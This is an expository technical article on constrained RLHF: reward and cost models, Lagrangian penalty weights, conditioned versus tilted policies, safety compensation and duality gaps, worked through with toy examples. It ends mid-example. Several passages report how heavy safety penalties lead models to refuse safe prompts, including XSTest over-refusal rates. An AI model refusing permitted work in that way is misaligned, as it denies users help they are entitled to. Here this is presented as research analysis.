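# Duality gaps between hard safety constraints and Lagrangian penalties in constrained RLHF

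## How a safety limit becomes a penalty weight in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant whose answers people prefer. In constrained RLHF, developers look for the most helpful model that keeps harm within a set limit. In practice, they rarely train against the limit itself. Instead, they multiply a learned harm score by a penalty weight, subtract the result from a learned helpfulness score, and maximise the difference. Duality theory, the part of optimisation that relates limits to penalty weights, can be used to determine when replacing the limit with a penalty is harmless. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University, brought this method to RLHF from earlier work on safe reinforcement learning.

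### The reward model and the KL term

RLHF starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards.

In symbols, the language model is a policy π: it gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. The reward model assigns each response a number r(x, y). It usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is

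$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding ten to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. This doesn't interfere with maximising reward, but it makes setting a limit much harder.

The last stage maximises the objective

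$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from a training distribution D and π's responses to them. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the fine-tuned model with which the last stage began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over π's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between π's probability for a response and π_ref's. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π assigns more probability to responses that are rare under π_ref. The KL coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

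The KL penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit those mistakes. The penalty also imposes a hard constraint, because it is infinite if the policy gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref.

### Why harm has a score of its own

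When a request is itself harmful, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and a single reward has to combine them. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other sets out a plan. The plan is more helpful, but the refusal is less harmful. A crowdworker asked for one overall preference must decide individually how to weigh the two, and the reward model then learns a mixture of many workers' decisions.

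Dai and colleagues therefore collected the judgments separately. Annotators first labelled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, where a safe pair had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a separate cost model, c(x, y).

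The labels matter because rankings alone cannot say where harm begins. In the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) report that ordinary preference models struggle to capture such a threshold, which is what one would expect of scores that can all shift by ten without consequence. Their loss function for the cost model has two parts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

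Here y_w is the more harmful of two responses and y_l the less harmful, and the label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first part of the loss is the usual comparison between the two responses, and the second pushes costs above zero for responses labeled harmful and below zero for the rest. Dai and colleagues interpret the second part as comparing each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the safety boundary and has cost zero. After training, the sign of the cost classifies a response as safe or unsafe, and its size indicates how safe or unsafe it is. The cost is a learned estimate, so errors in the cost model carry over to any limit on c.

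### From every response to the average

With both scores at hand, one can write down what a developer presumably wants:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y)\le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ that } \pi \text{ can give.} \tag{1}$$

*Safe RLHF* starts from this per-response constraint. (Its main text omits the KL term from the formula, but its training procedure includes it. Later papers mostly write the term into the objective.) The constraint is strict, since a policy that gives one unsafe response in a million violates it. Language models that compute token probabilities with the usual softmax function give every sequence of tokens a positive probability. So if any unsafe response exists, such a model cannot satisfy (1) exactly unless something filters its output.

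Dai and colleagues give a more practical reason for abandoning it. A guarantee over all possible responses to a prompt is hard to reach with reinforcement learning, which learns from samples. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, say much the same of neural networks in general and call the substitute what it is, a relaxation. Write C(π) for the expected cost over prompts and responses. The substitute is

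$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d. \tag{2}$$

The average constraint has the same form as the reward term and can be estimated from a batch of sampled responses. The developer chooses the limit d. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al.) writes the constraint as C(π) + d ≤ 0, so its d is the negative of the limit here. In the notation used here, its three rounds of training had limits of 0, −3 and −3.

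The limit is described as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only indirectly. An invented example with one prompt and three possible responses shows this, leaving out the KL term.

| Response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −4 |
| Careful answer | 3 | −1 |
| Reckless answer | 5 | 2 |

Under the per-response constraint, the best policy always gives the careful answer, for a reward of 3. Under an average constraint with d = 0, the best policy gives the careful answer two-thirds of the time and the reckless answer one-third of the time, for an average reward of about 3.67. Its average cost is zero, so it meets the limit even though a third of its responses are unsafe. Lowering d to −1 removes the reckless answer. Lowering it further to −3 makes the best policy refuse two-thirds of the time, although the careful answer is safe.

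The average also runs over prompts. Harmless questions tend to get answers with low harm scores, which offset the high scores of unsafe answers to other prompts. Adding cooking questions to the prompt set can therefore bring a model within the limit even if the model itself hasn't changed.

### From the average to a weight

The second replacement removes the constraint altogether. The Lagrangian adds to the objective the slack in the constraint, d − C(π), times a non-negative number λ, the multiplier or penalty weight:

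$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\,J(\pi)+\lambda\big(d-C(\pi)\big)\Big]. \tag{3}$$

For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the inner step is ordinary RLHF with the reward r − λc. This makes the method attractive, because existing training software can be reused with only a new score. Every policy within the limit has non-negative slack, so for every λ the inner maximum is at least as large as the best value that (2) allows. The outer step chooses the λ that gives the smallest of these upper bounds. If even that bound is above the best value under the constraint, the difference is the duality gap.

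Dai and colleagues write the two operations in the opposite order, with the choice of policy outside and the choice of λ inside. Taken literally, this is the same as problem (2). If a policy exceeds the limit, the inner step can lower the value without bound by increasing λ. If the policy is within the limit, the inner step can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the plain objective. But their algorithm never completes the inner step. It alternates small steps on the policy and on λ, and each policy step treats the current λ as an ordinary weight.

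### How the multiplier moves

At each iteration the model answers a batch of prompts and the two scorers rate the answers. A policy-gradient method called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes responses with a high value of r − λc somewhat more likely. The program then compares the measured average cost, call it Ĉ, with the limit. In its plainest form, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives for teams of cooperating agents and not for language models, the rule for the multiplier is

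$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\;\lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat C_k - d)\big\},$$

where η is a step size. When measured cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, and the next policy step penalises harm more heavily. When there is slack, λ falls and reward counts for more. At zero it stops falling, since a negative weight would reward harm.

Dai and colleagues use a variant that works on the logarithm of λ and takes Ĉ from a moving average of recent costs:

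$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat C_k - d).$$

The second round of *Safe RLHF* started with λ = 0.5, a step size α of 0.04 and a limit of −3. If the measured cost at the start is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, so ln λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04 and λ goes from 0.50 to about 0.52. If the cost is −5 instead, λ drops to about 0.48. Because the update is applied to ln λ, the multiplier never reaches zero. It moves slowly when it is small because λ also scales the step.

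Dai and colleagues' implementation differs from (3) in how it applies the KL penalty. They subtract half of the penalty from the reward and add half to the cost, then divide the combined loss by 1 + λ. Multiplying through by 1 + λ shows that the policy step maximises r − λc minus a KL penalty with coefficient β(1 + λ)/2, which equals β when λ is 1 and 2β when λ is 3. In their runs, a rising λ therefore steers the model away from harm and also keeps it closer to the reference policy, whereas the KL coefficient in (3) stays fixed.

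### Fixed and adapted weights

A developer can also fix λ before training. This sets how much reward offsets one unit of cost, but it doesn't set the average cost of the trained model. If λis adapted instead, the developer sets the limit on average cost and training determines λ. Dai and colleagues prefer to adapt λ because manual weights must be retuned for each application, and they report that it gave a better balance than fixed weights in their experiments. Researchers have not settled on one approach, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

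In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model frozen and estimate λ once from a small set of prompts and sampled responses. They then use r − λc, the reward minus λ times the safety cost, to choose among the model's outputs. They call the resulting λ a shadow price, the economic term for the value of one more unit of a scarce allowance. When the limit binds and λ is right, the average cost equals the limit. If the reward-maximising policy already satisfies the limit, the right λ is zero.

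Fixed and adapted penalty weights differ less than they seem to in what they can achieve. Once an adapted weight λ stops changing, the resulting policy maximises a fixed weighted sum, provided that training has found the maximum. If no fixed λ leads to the desired policy, a search that settles on some λ will not lead there either.

The search may also fail to converge. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that alternating updates can circle around the solution, so that only the average over many iterations approaches it. Developers deploy the last model of a training run, not an average. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) note in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that fixing λ and solving the unconstrained problem is not always advisable, and they cite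 the term "scalarization fallacy" for this mistake.

### Several limits at once

Harm has many kinds, and a developer may want a separate limit for each. The 14 categories of *Safe RLHF*, which its cost model merges into a single number, could each have a cost and a limit. With m expected costs C₁, …, C_m and limits d₁, …, d_m, the Lagrangian becomes

$$\min_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\,J(\pi)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\big(d_i-C_i(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

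Each multiplier is updated according to the excess in its own constraint, but all of them act on one policy. A heavier weight on privacy violations may therefore raise or lower measured misinformation, and the other multipliers then change too. Li and colleagues combine fixed and adapted weights in a single score. The user sets constant weights for the qualities to maximise, and the multipliers set the weights for those that only have to clear a threshold.

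The developer chooses which quality to maximise and which to constrain. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which also has a vector of multipliers, reverses the usual roles in its experiment by maximising a safety score subject to a minimum level of helpfulness.

### Which replacement changes the policy

The 2023 formulation is still in use. Du and colleagues, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) all start from it, as do Li and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues in 2026, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the "standard constrained RLHF objective". The 2025 paper on high-confidence constraints criticizes *Safe RLHF* for offering no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average constraint. This is a fair criticism of estimation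 from samples, but even a perfect estimate of the average cost would not show whether constraining the average, or penalizing cost with the weight, leads to the policy the developer wanted.

The three responses in the table show that it sometimes does. At λ = 0.8 the refusal scores 3.2, the careful answer 3.8 and the reckless answer 3.4, so a plain penalty selects the same policy as the per-response constraint. If the careful answer were less useful and earned 1.5 instead of 3, the per-response constraint would still select it, because it is the better of the two safe responses. But no penalty weight would select it, because it beats the refusal only if λ is below 0.5 and the reckless answer only if λ is above about 1.17.

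Changing the limit does not help here. With d = −1, a policy that refuses or answers recklessly with equal probability has an average cost of −1 and an average reward of 2.5, so it beats the careful answer even under problem (2). The damage comes from averaging, before any multiplier is introduced. Whether replacing the limit on the average with a penalty weight can itself do damage depends on which policies training can reach and on how the KL term, which this example omits, affects the choice among them.

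## Conditioning on safety and tilting towards it

The KL term makes a trained model spread its probability over several responses instead of always giving the best one. It also allows both constrained problems to be solved exactly, one prompt at a time. Under the per-response constraint, the solution is to condition on safety, which removes the unsafe responses and scales up the remaining probabilities proportionally so that they sum to one. Under the average constraint, the solution is a tilt, which leaves every response some probability but gives less to those with higher costs. Raising the penalty weight does not, in general, turn the tilt into the conditioned policy.

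### Deriving both policies

Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Suppose a policy should maximise the average of some score s(y) minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. Define

$$\pi_s(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(s(y)/\beta\big)}{Z_s}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(s(y)/\beta\big).$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives s(y) = β log(π_s(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z_s. When this expression replaces s in the objective, π_ref cancels:

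$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z_s - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_s).$$

Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its largest value, zero, only when π = π_s. So π_s is the only maximiser, and the maximum is β log Z_s.

For the average constraint with multiplier λ, the score is r − λc, and the solution is the tilt

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-\lambda c(y)}{\beta}\Big). \tag{4}$$

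With m costs, the exponent becomes (r − λ₁c₁ − … − λ_m c_m)/β. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula for several safety scores and states each limit as a margin by which the trained model's score must exceed the reference model's.

The inner maximum of the Lagrangian now has a closed form too:

$$g(\lambda) = \lambda d + \beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-\lambda c(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

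The dual function has slope d − C(π_λ), and its second derivative is the variance of the cost under π_λ, divided by β. The function is therefore convex, and the average cost falls as λ rises, so only one λ makes the average cost equal a binding limit.

Under the per-response constraint, an allowed policy gives unsafe responses no probability at all. The identity above still holds if the sums run over safe responses only, with the plain reward as the score. This gives the conditioned policy

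$$\pi_{\mathrm{cond}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\mathbf{1}\{c(y)\le 0\}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big), \tag{5}$$

where the indicator **1**{c ≤ 0} is one for safe responses and zero for the rest. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, reach it by setting the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity, which makes its exponential zero. They assume that on every prompt the reference policy gives safe responses a total probability of at least some δ > 0. They consider this a mild assumption, since a refusal is always possible.

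RLHF without a safety term produces the policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). Removing its unsafe responses and renormalising gives exactly (5), so one could also obtain the conditioned policy by training for helpfulness alone and resampling until a response passes a safety check.

The policy in (5) depends on the cost only through its sign, while the policy in (4) also depends on the cost's size, even among safe responses.

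### Three responses, worked through

Take one prompt with three possible responses, a KL coefficient of β = 1 and a limit of d = 0.

| Response | Reward r | Cost c | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −2 | 0.2 |
| Careful answer | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Full answer | 3 | +1 | 0.5 |

For the conditioned policy, the refusal has weight 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.2, the careful answer has weight 0.3 × e¹ ≈ 0.815, and the full answer has weight zero. Dividing by the sum, about 1.015, gives probabilities of 0.197, 0.803 and 0. A developer who started from ordinary RLHF and resampled until the response was safe would need about eleven draws on average, because that policy gives the full answer 90.8% of the time.

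The tilt gives the refusal, the careful answer and the full answer weights of 0.2e^{2λ}, 0.3e^{1+λ} and 0.5e^{3−λ}. The average cost is zero when the weight of the full answer equals the weight of the careful answer plus twice the weight of the refusal. This happens at λ ≈ 0.868, where the probabilities are 0.156, 0.266 and 0.578. The average cost is then −0.312 − 0.266 + 0.578 = 0, so the model is safe on average even though 58% of its responses are unsafe.

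The reference policy gave an unsafe response only half the time. Its average cost was −0.2, so it already met the limit, and training used up the slack to gain reward. A limit in Huang and colleagues' form would at least prevent this rise in average cost. With a margin of zero, the average cost may not exceed −0.2, and the right multiplier is 1. Each response's reward is 2 more than its cost, so at λ = 1 all three responses score the same and the tilt leaves the reference policy unchanged.

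Could a larger λ recover the conditioned policy? Differentiating the logarithm of (4) shows how each probability responds to the weight:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\log\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{C(\pi_\lambda)-c(y)}{\beta}.$$

As λ rises, a response gains probability only while its cost is below the current average. The careful answer, with a cost of −1, therefore gains until the average cost reaches −1, at λ ≈ 1.54. Its probability there is 0.369, well below the 0.803 it has after conditioning. From then on it loses probability to the refusal. The model refuses 83% of the time at λ = 3 and 97% at λ = 5.

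As λ goes to infinity, the tilted policy puts all its probability on refusing. Any finite λ leaves the full answer some probability, because an exponential is never zero, while the limit removes both the full answer and the careful one. So no λ gives the conditioned policy. The same holds whenever safe responses differ in cost, because the limit keeps only the responses with the lowest cost. If the careful answer also had a cost of −2, the limit would be the conditioned policy.

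As in the earlier example, the damage comes from averaging. The best value of the objective, reward minus the KL penalty, is about 1.987 under the average constraint and 0.015 under the per-response constraint. The multiplier of 0.868 attains the optimum under the average constraint exactly, but the developer did not mean to pose that problem.

### A penalty on unsafe responses only

The obvious repair is to stop rewarding safe responses for being even safer. Replace the cost by an indicator that is one for unsafe responses and zero for safe ones:

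$$\pi_\lambda(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{c(y)>0\}}{\beta}\Big). \tag{6}$$

The refusal and the careful answer now keep the same ratio, about 1 to 4, at every λ. Only the full answer loses weight.

| λ | Tilt by cost: refuse / careful / full | Penalty on unsafe only: refuse / careful / full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 / 0.074 / 0.908 | 0.018 / 0.074 / 0.908 |
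| 2 | 0.597 / 0.329 / 0.074 | 0.084 / 0.343 / 0.572 |
| 5 | 0.973 / 0.027 / 0.00001 | 0.185 / 0.753 / 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.9998 / 0.0002 / below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.197 / 0.803 / 0.0004 |
| Limit | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.197 / 0.803 / 0 |

Tilting by cost suppresses the full answer much faster, but it also suppresses the careful answer. Penalizing unsafe responses requires a heavier weight, and the resulting policy converges to the conditioned policy.

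Kim and colleagues prove this convergence in general, and their proof says how heavy the weight must be. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the unsafe probability is at most ε on every prompt once

$$\lambda \;\ge\; (r_{\max}-r_{\min}) + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, the rewards span 3 and safe responses have a reference probability of δ = 0.5, so the middle term is zero. For an unsafe probability of 1%, the bound is about 7.6, while the exact requirement is 6.9. For one in a million, the bound is about 16.8. Each further tenfold reduction in the unsafe probability adds only about 2.3β, so a very low rate of unsafe responses doesn't require an enormous weight. If the reference model almost never gives a safe response to a prompt, the middle term raises the requirement, again only logarithmically.

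Still, no finite penalty weight enforces a requirement of exactly zero. This requirement is equivalent to constraining the expected value of the indicator to be at most zero. For each λ, the Lagrangian's maximum in the example is log(1.0155 + 10.043e^{−λ}), which is an upper bound on the constrained optimum of 0.0154. The bound is 0.0799 at λ = 5 and 0.0158 at λ = 10, and it approaches the optimum as λ grows. The constrained optimum equals the infimum of these bounds, so there is no duality gap, although no finite λ attains the infimum.

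Strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition, fails here because it requires an allowed policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare, and no policy has an unsafe probability below zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, infer from such a failure that strong duality, the absence of a gap, is very likely to fail for strict constraints. That seems too strong for unrestricted policies. Slater's condition is sufficient for a zero gap but not necessary, and in the example the values agree without it. However, the example has no finite optimal multiplier. A training program that raises λ in proportion to the measured unsafe probability would therefore never settle, which may be why Peng and colleagues cap the weight in their own method.

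Very large weights also cause numerical problems. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses losses in which the penalty appears inside an exponential. At large weights this factor explodes or vanishes, and the gradients become useless. *BSO* and the method of Kim and colleagues both avoid this by editing the training data. Both build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of ranked responses without a separate reward model. If annotators found an unsafe response more helpful than a safe one, these methods swap the two so that the safe response counts as the winner. If both responses are unsafe, they discard the pair.

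The swap changes the ranking as a heavy penalty would. In the example, the full answer's reward is 2 higher than the careful one's, so any λ above 2 reverses their order. The loss can then keep a moderate extra margin between safe and unsafe responses. Kim and colleagues tried margins from 0 to 20 and found a high share of safe responses at all of them, including 0, while a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

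The infinite weight has not quite disappeared, though. In an idealised version of this training, a safe response always beats an unsafe one, and DPO's logistic loss can fit that preference exactly only if the log-ratio of their probabilities becomes infinite. A network with a softmax output can approach the conditioned policy but not reach it.

### When one prompt pays for another

Peng and colleagues use the term safety compensation for slack on some prompts offsetting violations on others, as happened with the cooking questions earlier. In their example, a model gives one response to each of two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. If the prompts are equally common, the average cost is −2.5, which is within a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. The cost of that response could double to +10 before the average reached the limit.

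Safety compensation also occurs in training. Peng and colleagues started one fine-tuning run from a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training against the average constraint did not make the model safer, because the multiplier's update rule lowers λ whenever the average cost is below the threshold.

Compensation depends on negative costs, which are often impossible in other areas of safe reinforcement learning. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) study simulated agents whose cost is zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. An expected cost of zero then means that the agent never enters an unsafe state, so the average and strict constraints are equivalent when the threshold is zero, but not when it is positive. Wagner and colleagues consider positive thresholds appropriate for soft limits such as wear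 or battery use, but not where any violation is a catastrophe. Dai and colleagues train their cost model to give safe responses negative costs, so even a limit of zero in *Safe RLHF* leaves room for violations.

### A multiplier for each prompt

A developer could stop low costs on some prompts from offsetting high costs on others by setting a limit for each prompt. Let C_x(π) be the expected cost of the responses to prompt x, and require C_x(π) ≤ 0 for every x. The Lagrangian then has a multiplier λ(x) for every prompt, and each prompt gets its own tilted distribution, proportional to π_ref exp((r − λ(x)c)/β). Where the limit binds, λ(x) is just large enough to bring that prompt's expected cost down to zero, and elsewhere λ(x) is zero.

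Suppose the three responses above answer a dangerous prompt, and an equally common harmless prompt has two answers, a brief one with reward 1 and cost −3 and a detailed one with reward 3 and cost −1. The reference policy gives each with probability 1/2. Both are safe, so there is no reason to discourage the detailed one.

| Multipliers (dangerous, harmless) | Full answer to the dangerous prompt | Detailed answer to the harmless prompt | Average cost over both prompts |
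|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 91% | 88% | −0.22 |
| 0.87, 0.87 | 58% | 57% | −0.93 |
| 0.87, 0 | 58% | 88% | −0.62 |

A single limit of zero on the overall average gives the first row. The harmless prompt provides enough slack for λ to be zero, and the dangerous prompt gets the full answer 91% of the time. Tightening the overall limit to about −0.93 gives the second row, where the dangerous prompt meets a limit of zero but the harmless one needlessly loses many of its detailed answers. The third row satisfies both limits with the least sacrifice. One global λ cannot produce it because the two prompts need different values.

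Even the third row allows an unsafe response to the dangerous prompt 58% of the time. A limit for each prompt still applies to an average over responses, so it prevents compensation between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. Preventing both with raw costs would require constraints on individual prompt-response pairs.

*Everywhere Learning* (2026) studies machine learning with such pointwise constraints, and its multiplier is a function λ(z) with one value for each data pair z. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies pointwise constraints to fine-tuning language models, and its appendix confirms that averaging the constraint reduces this function to a single number. These constraints apply to the loss on examples from a dataset, so they do not ban every unsafe response the model could produce.

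*Learning Samples Importance* (2026) points out that learning a separate multiplier for each training example provides none for a new example. This need not be a problem once a policy has been trained, because it no longer uses multipliers. But LARA, the method of *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leaves the model frozen and applies the penalty whenever a user sends a prompt. LARA can use its single λ for any new prompt, but it would have to predict a prompt-specific λ(x).

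The usual answer is to learn λ(x) with a second neural network. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have done this for years to enforce limits on each state. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) trains such a multiplier network alongside the policy, and *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, includes a version of it because limits on whole-trajectory averages inevitably allow some unsafe runs. But the extra network makes training less stable. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard multiplier update causes severe oscillations when applied to a network, and the usual remedies work only when the multiplier is a single number. The paper's remedy includes fitting the network to target values by supervised regression.

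### The case for keeping the average

The average constraint is, however, easy to work with. It needs only one multiplier, λ, however many prompts there are, and g(λ) is smooth and convex. Huang and colleagues use this to compute λ before training. They illustrate the calculation with 128 responses from the reference model to each of 1,000 prompts. The scores of these responses can be reused for a different limit or a different β, and once λ is known, one training run is enough.

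The developer can also set d below zero, as Dai and colleagues did in their later rounds. How much this improves safety depends on how low costs can go. If no response has a cost below −m, keeping the average cost at or below d < 0 guarantees that at most 1 − |d|/m of responses are unsafe. This guarantee is strong only if d is close to the lowest possible cost. With d = −1 in the three-response example, 21% of responses are still unsafe. Reducing that to 1% requires a d of about −1.77, and the model then refuses 79% of the time, compared with 20% under conditioning.

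Real models can also have a low average cost and still produce unsafe responses. When Peng and colleagues scored the public Safe RLHF model built on Alpaca-7B, its average cost was −12.5, yet more than 9% of its responses had a cost above zero. Setting the limit on average cost well below zero helps, but a minority of responses can remain unsafe.

A better argument for averages is that the costs are estimates. A learned cost model can hardly distinguish a response with a cost of 0.01 from one with a cost of −0.01. Conditioning forbids the first and accepts the second, while the tilt treats them almost alike.

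Kim and colleagues' results on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, suggest that strictness leads to more refusals of safe prompts in practice. Some of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. SafeDPO, which aims at the conditioned policy, gave only harmless responses to the unsafe prompts but partly or fully refused 12.4% of the safe ones. *Safe RLHF*, which uses an average constraint, refused only 3.2% of the safe prompts, but its responses to the unsafe prompts were harmless 84.5% of the time.

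Formula (5) doesn't predict the extra refusals that Kim and colleagues attribute to the hard constraint. On a prompt where every plausible answer is safe, conditioning changes almost nothing, so the model should refuse about as often as one trained for helpfulness alone, which never refused a safe prompt on this benchmark. The more likely cause is the training, in which a network has to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe answers from labelled examples and apparently classes some safe answers as unsafe.

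## The duality gap and the shape of the achievable set

In the three-response example, the right multiplier gave exactly the best policy under the average constraint. Sometimes no multiplier does this, and whether one exists depends on which combinations of reward and cost the allowed policies can produce.

### The value function and its upper bounds

Let Π be the set of policies from which training can choose. It might contain every random policy, only the deterministic ones that always give the same response to a prompt, or only those that a particular network can represent. The value function is the best objective within a limit d:

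$$v(d) = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\{\,J(\pi) : C(\pi)\le d\,\}.$$

A looser limit admits more policies, so v never falls as d rises. The dual function, for the same limit and any λ ≥ 0, is

$$g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big[\,J(\pi)+\lambda\,(d-C(\pi))\,\big].$$

The closed form for g in the last section is the special case in which Π contains every policy. Weak duality is the fact that g(λ) is never below v(d). For any allowed policy with C(π) ≤ d and any λ ≥ 0,

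$$J(\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi)+\lambda\,(d-C(\pi))\;\le\; g(\lambda).$$

Choosing the best such π on the left and the best λ on the right gives

$$v(d)\;\le\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,g(\lambda),$$

and the difference between the two sides is the duality gap.

The proof requires no assumptions about J, C or Π. Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization* that weak duality holds even for non-convex problems, and that finding the best bound is always a convex problem. In the notation used here, each policy contributes a straight line in λ, and the maximum of these lines is a convex function. A gap can therefore remain even when the search finds the best λ, in which case no allowed policy reaches the bound.

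Penalised training does always solve some constrained problem. Suppose π_λ maximises J − λC, and let π be any policy whose cost is no higher than that of π_λ. Then

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi_\lambda)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi_\lambda)-C(\pi)\big)\;\le\;J(\pi_\lambda).$$

So π_λ is the best policy within the limit C(π_λ), but the developer didn't choose that limit. The optimality result goes back to Everett (1963), who applied multipliers to arbitrary functions on arbitrary sets in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. He called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, but he did not claim that it always finds one. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) stated in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* that for many problems of practical interest, no multipliers hit the required limits.

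### Sliding a line onto the achievable set

Each allowed policy is a point with its cost C on the horizontal axis and its objective J on the vertical axis, and together these points form the achievable set. Policies with the same penalised score J − λC lie on a straight line with slope λ. Raising the score moves this line upwards without changing its slope, and the maximisers are the last points of the set that it touches.

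For each weight λ, if the highest score is k, the line with that score lies on or above the whole achievable set. Its height at the cost limit d is g(λ) = k + λd.

A straight line resting on a set touches it only at points on the upper boundary of its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it, so the line misses any points inside a dent. A policy is supported if it maximises J − λC for some λ ≥ 0, and unsupported otherwise.

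The best bound comes from the line that passes lowest over d. Write h(d) for the highest objective value in the hull at a cost of at most d. If some allowed policy has a cost strictly below d, the lowest line has exactly this height, and so

$$\text{duality gap at } d \;=\; h(d)-v(d).$$

The duality gap is the depth of the dent in the achievable set's boundary at the constraint limit. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives an equivalent condition for minimisation problems: the Lagrangian method works at a given limit if and only if some tangent to the value function at that limit lies entirely below the function. For maximisation problems, the tangent must lie entirely above it.

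Researchers who study problems with several objectives know this limitation well. They usually want the Pareto set, the trade-offs in which no objective can improve unless another gets worse, and a standard way to generate it is to optimise weighted sums of the objectives with many different weights. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for why this method reaches all parts of the Pareto set only when its curve is convex. They minimise every objective, whereas here reward is maximised, so the matching condition is a concave value function, in which each further unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the last.

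### Refuse, hedge or comply

Take one prompt and three deterministic policies, and leave out the KL term.
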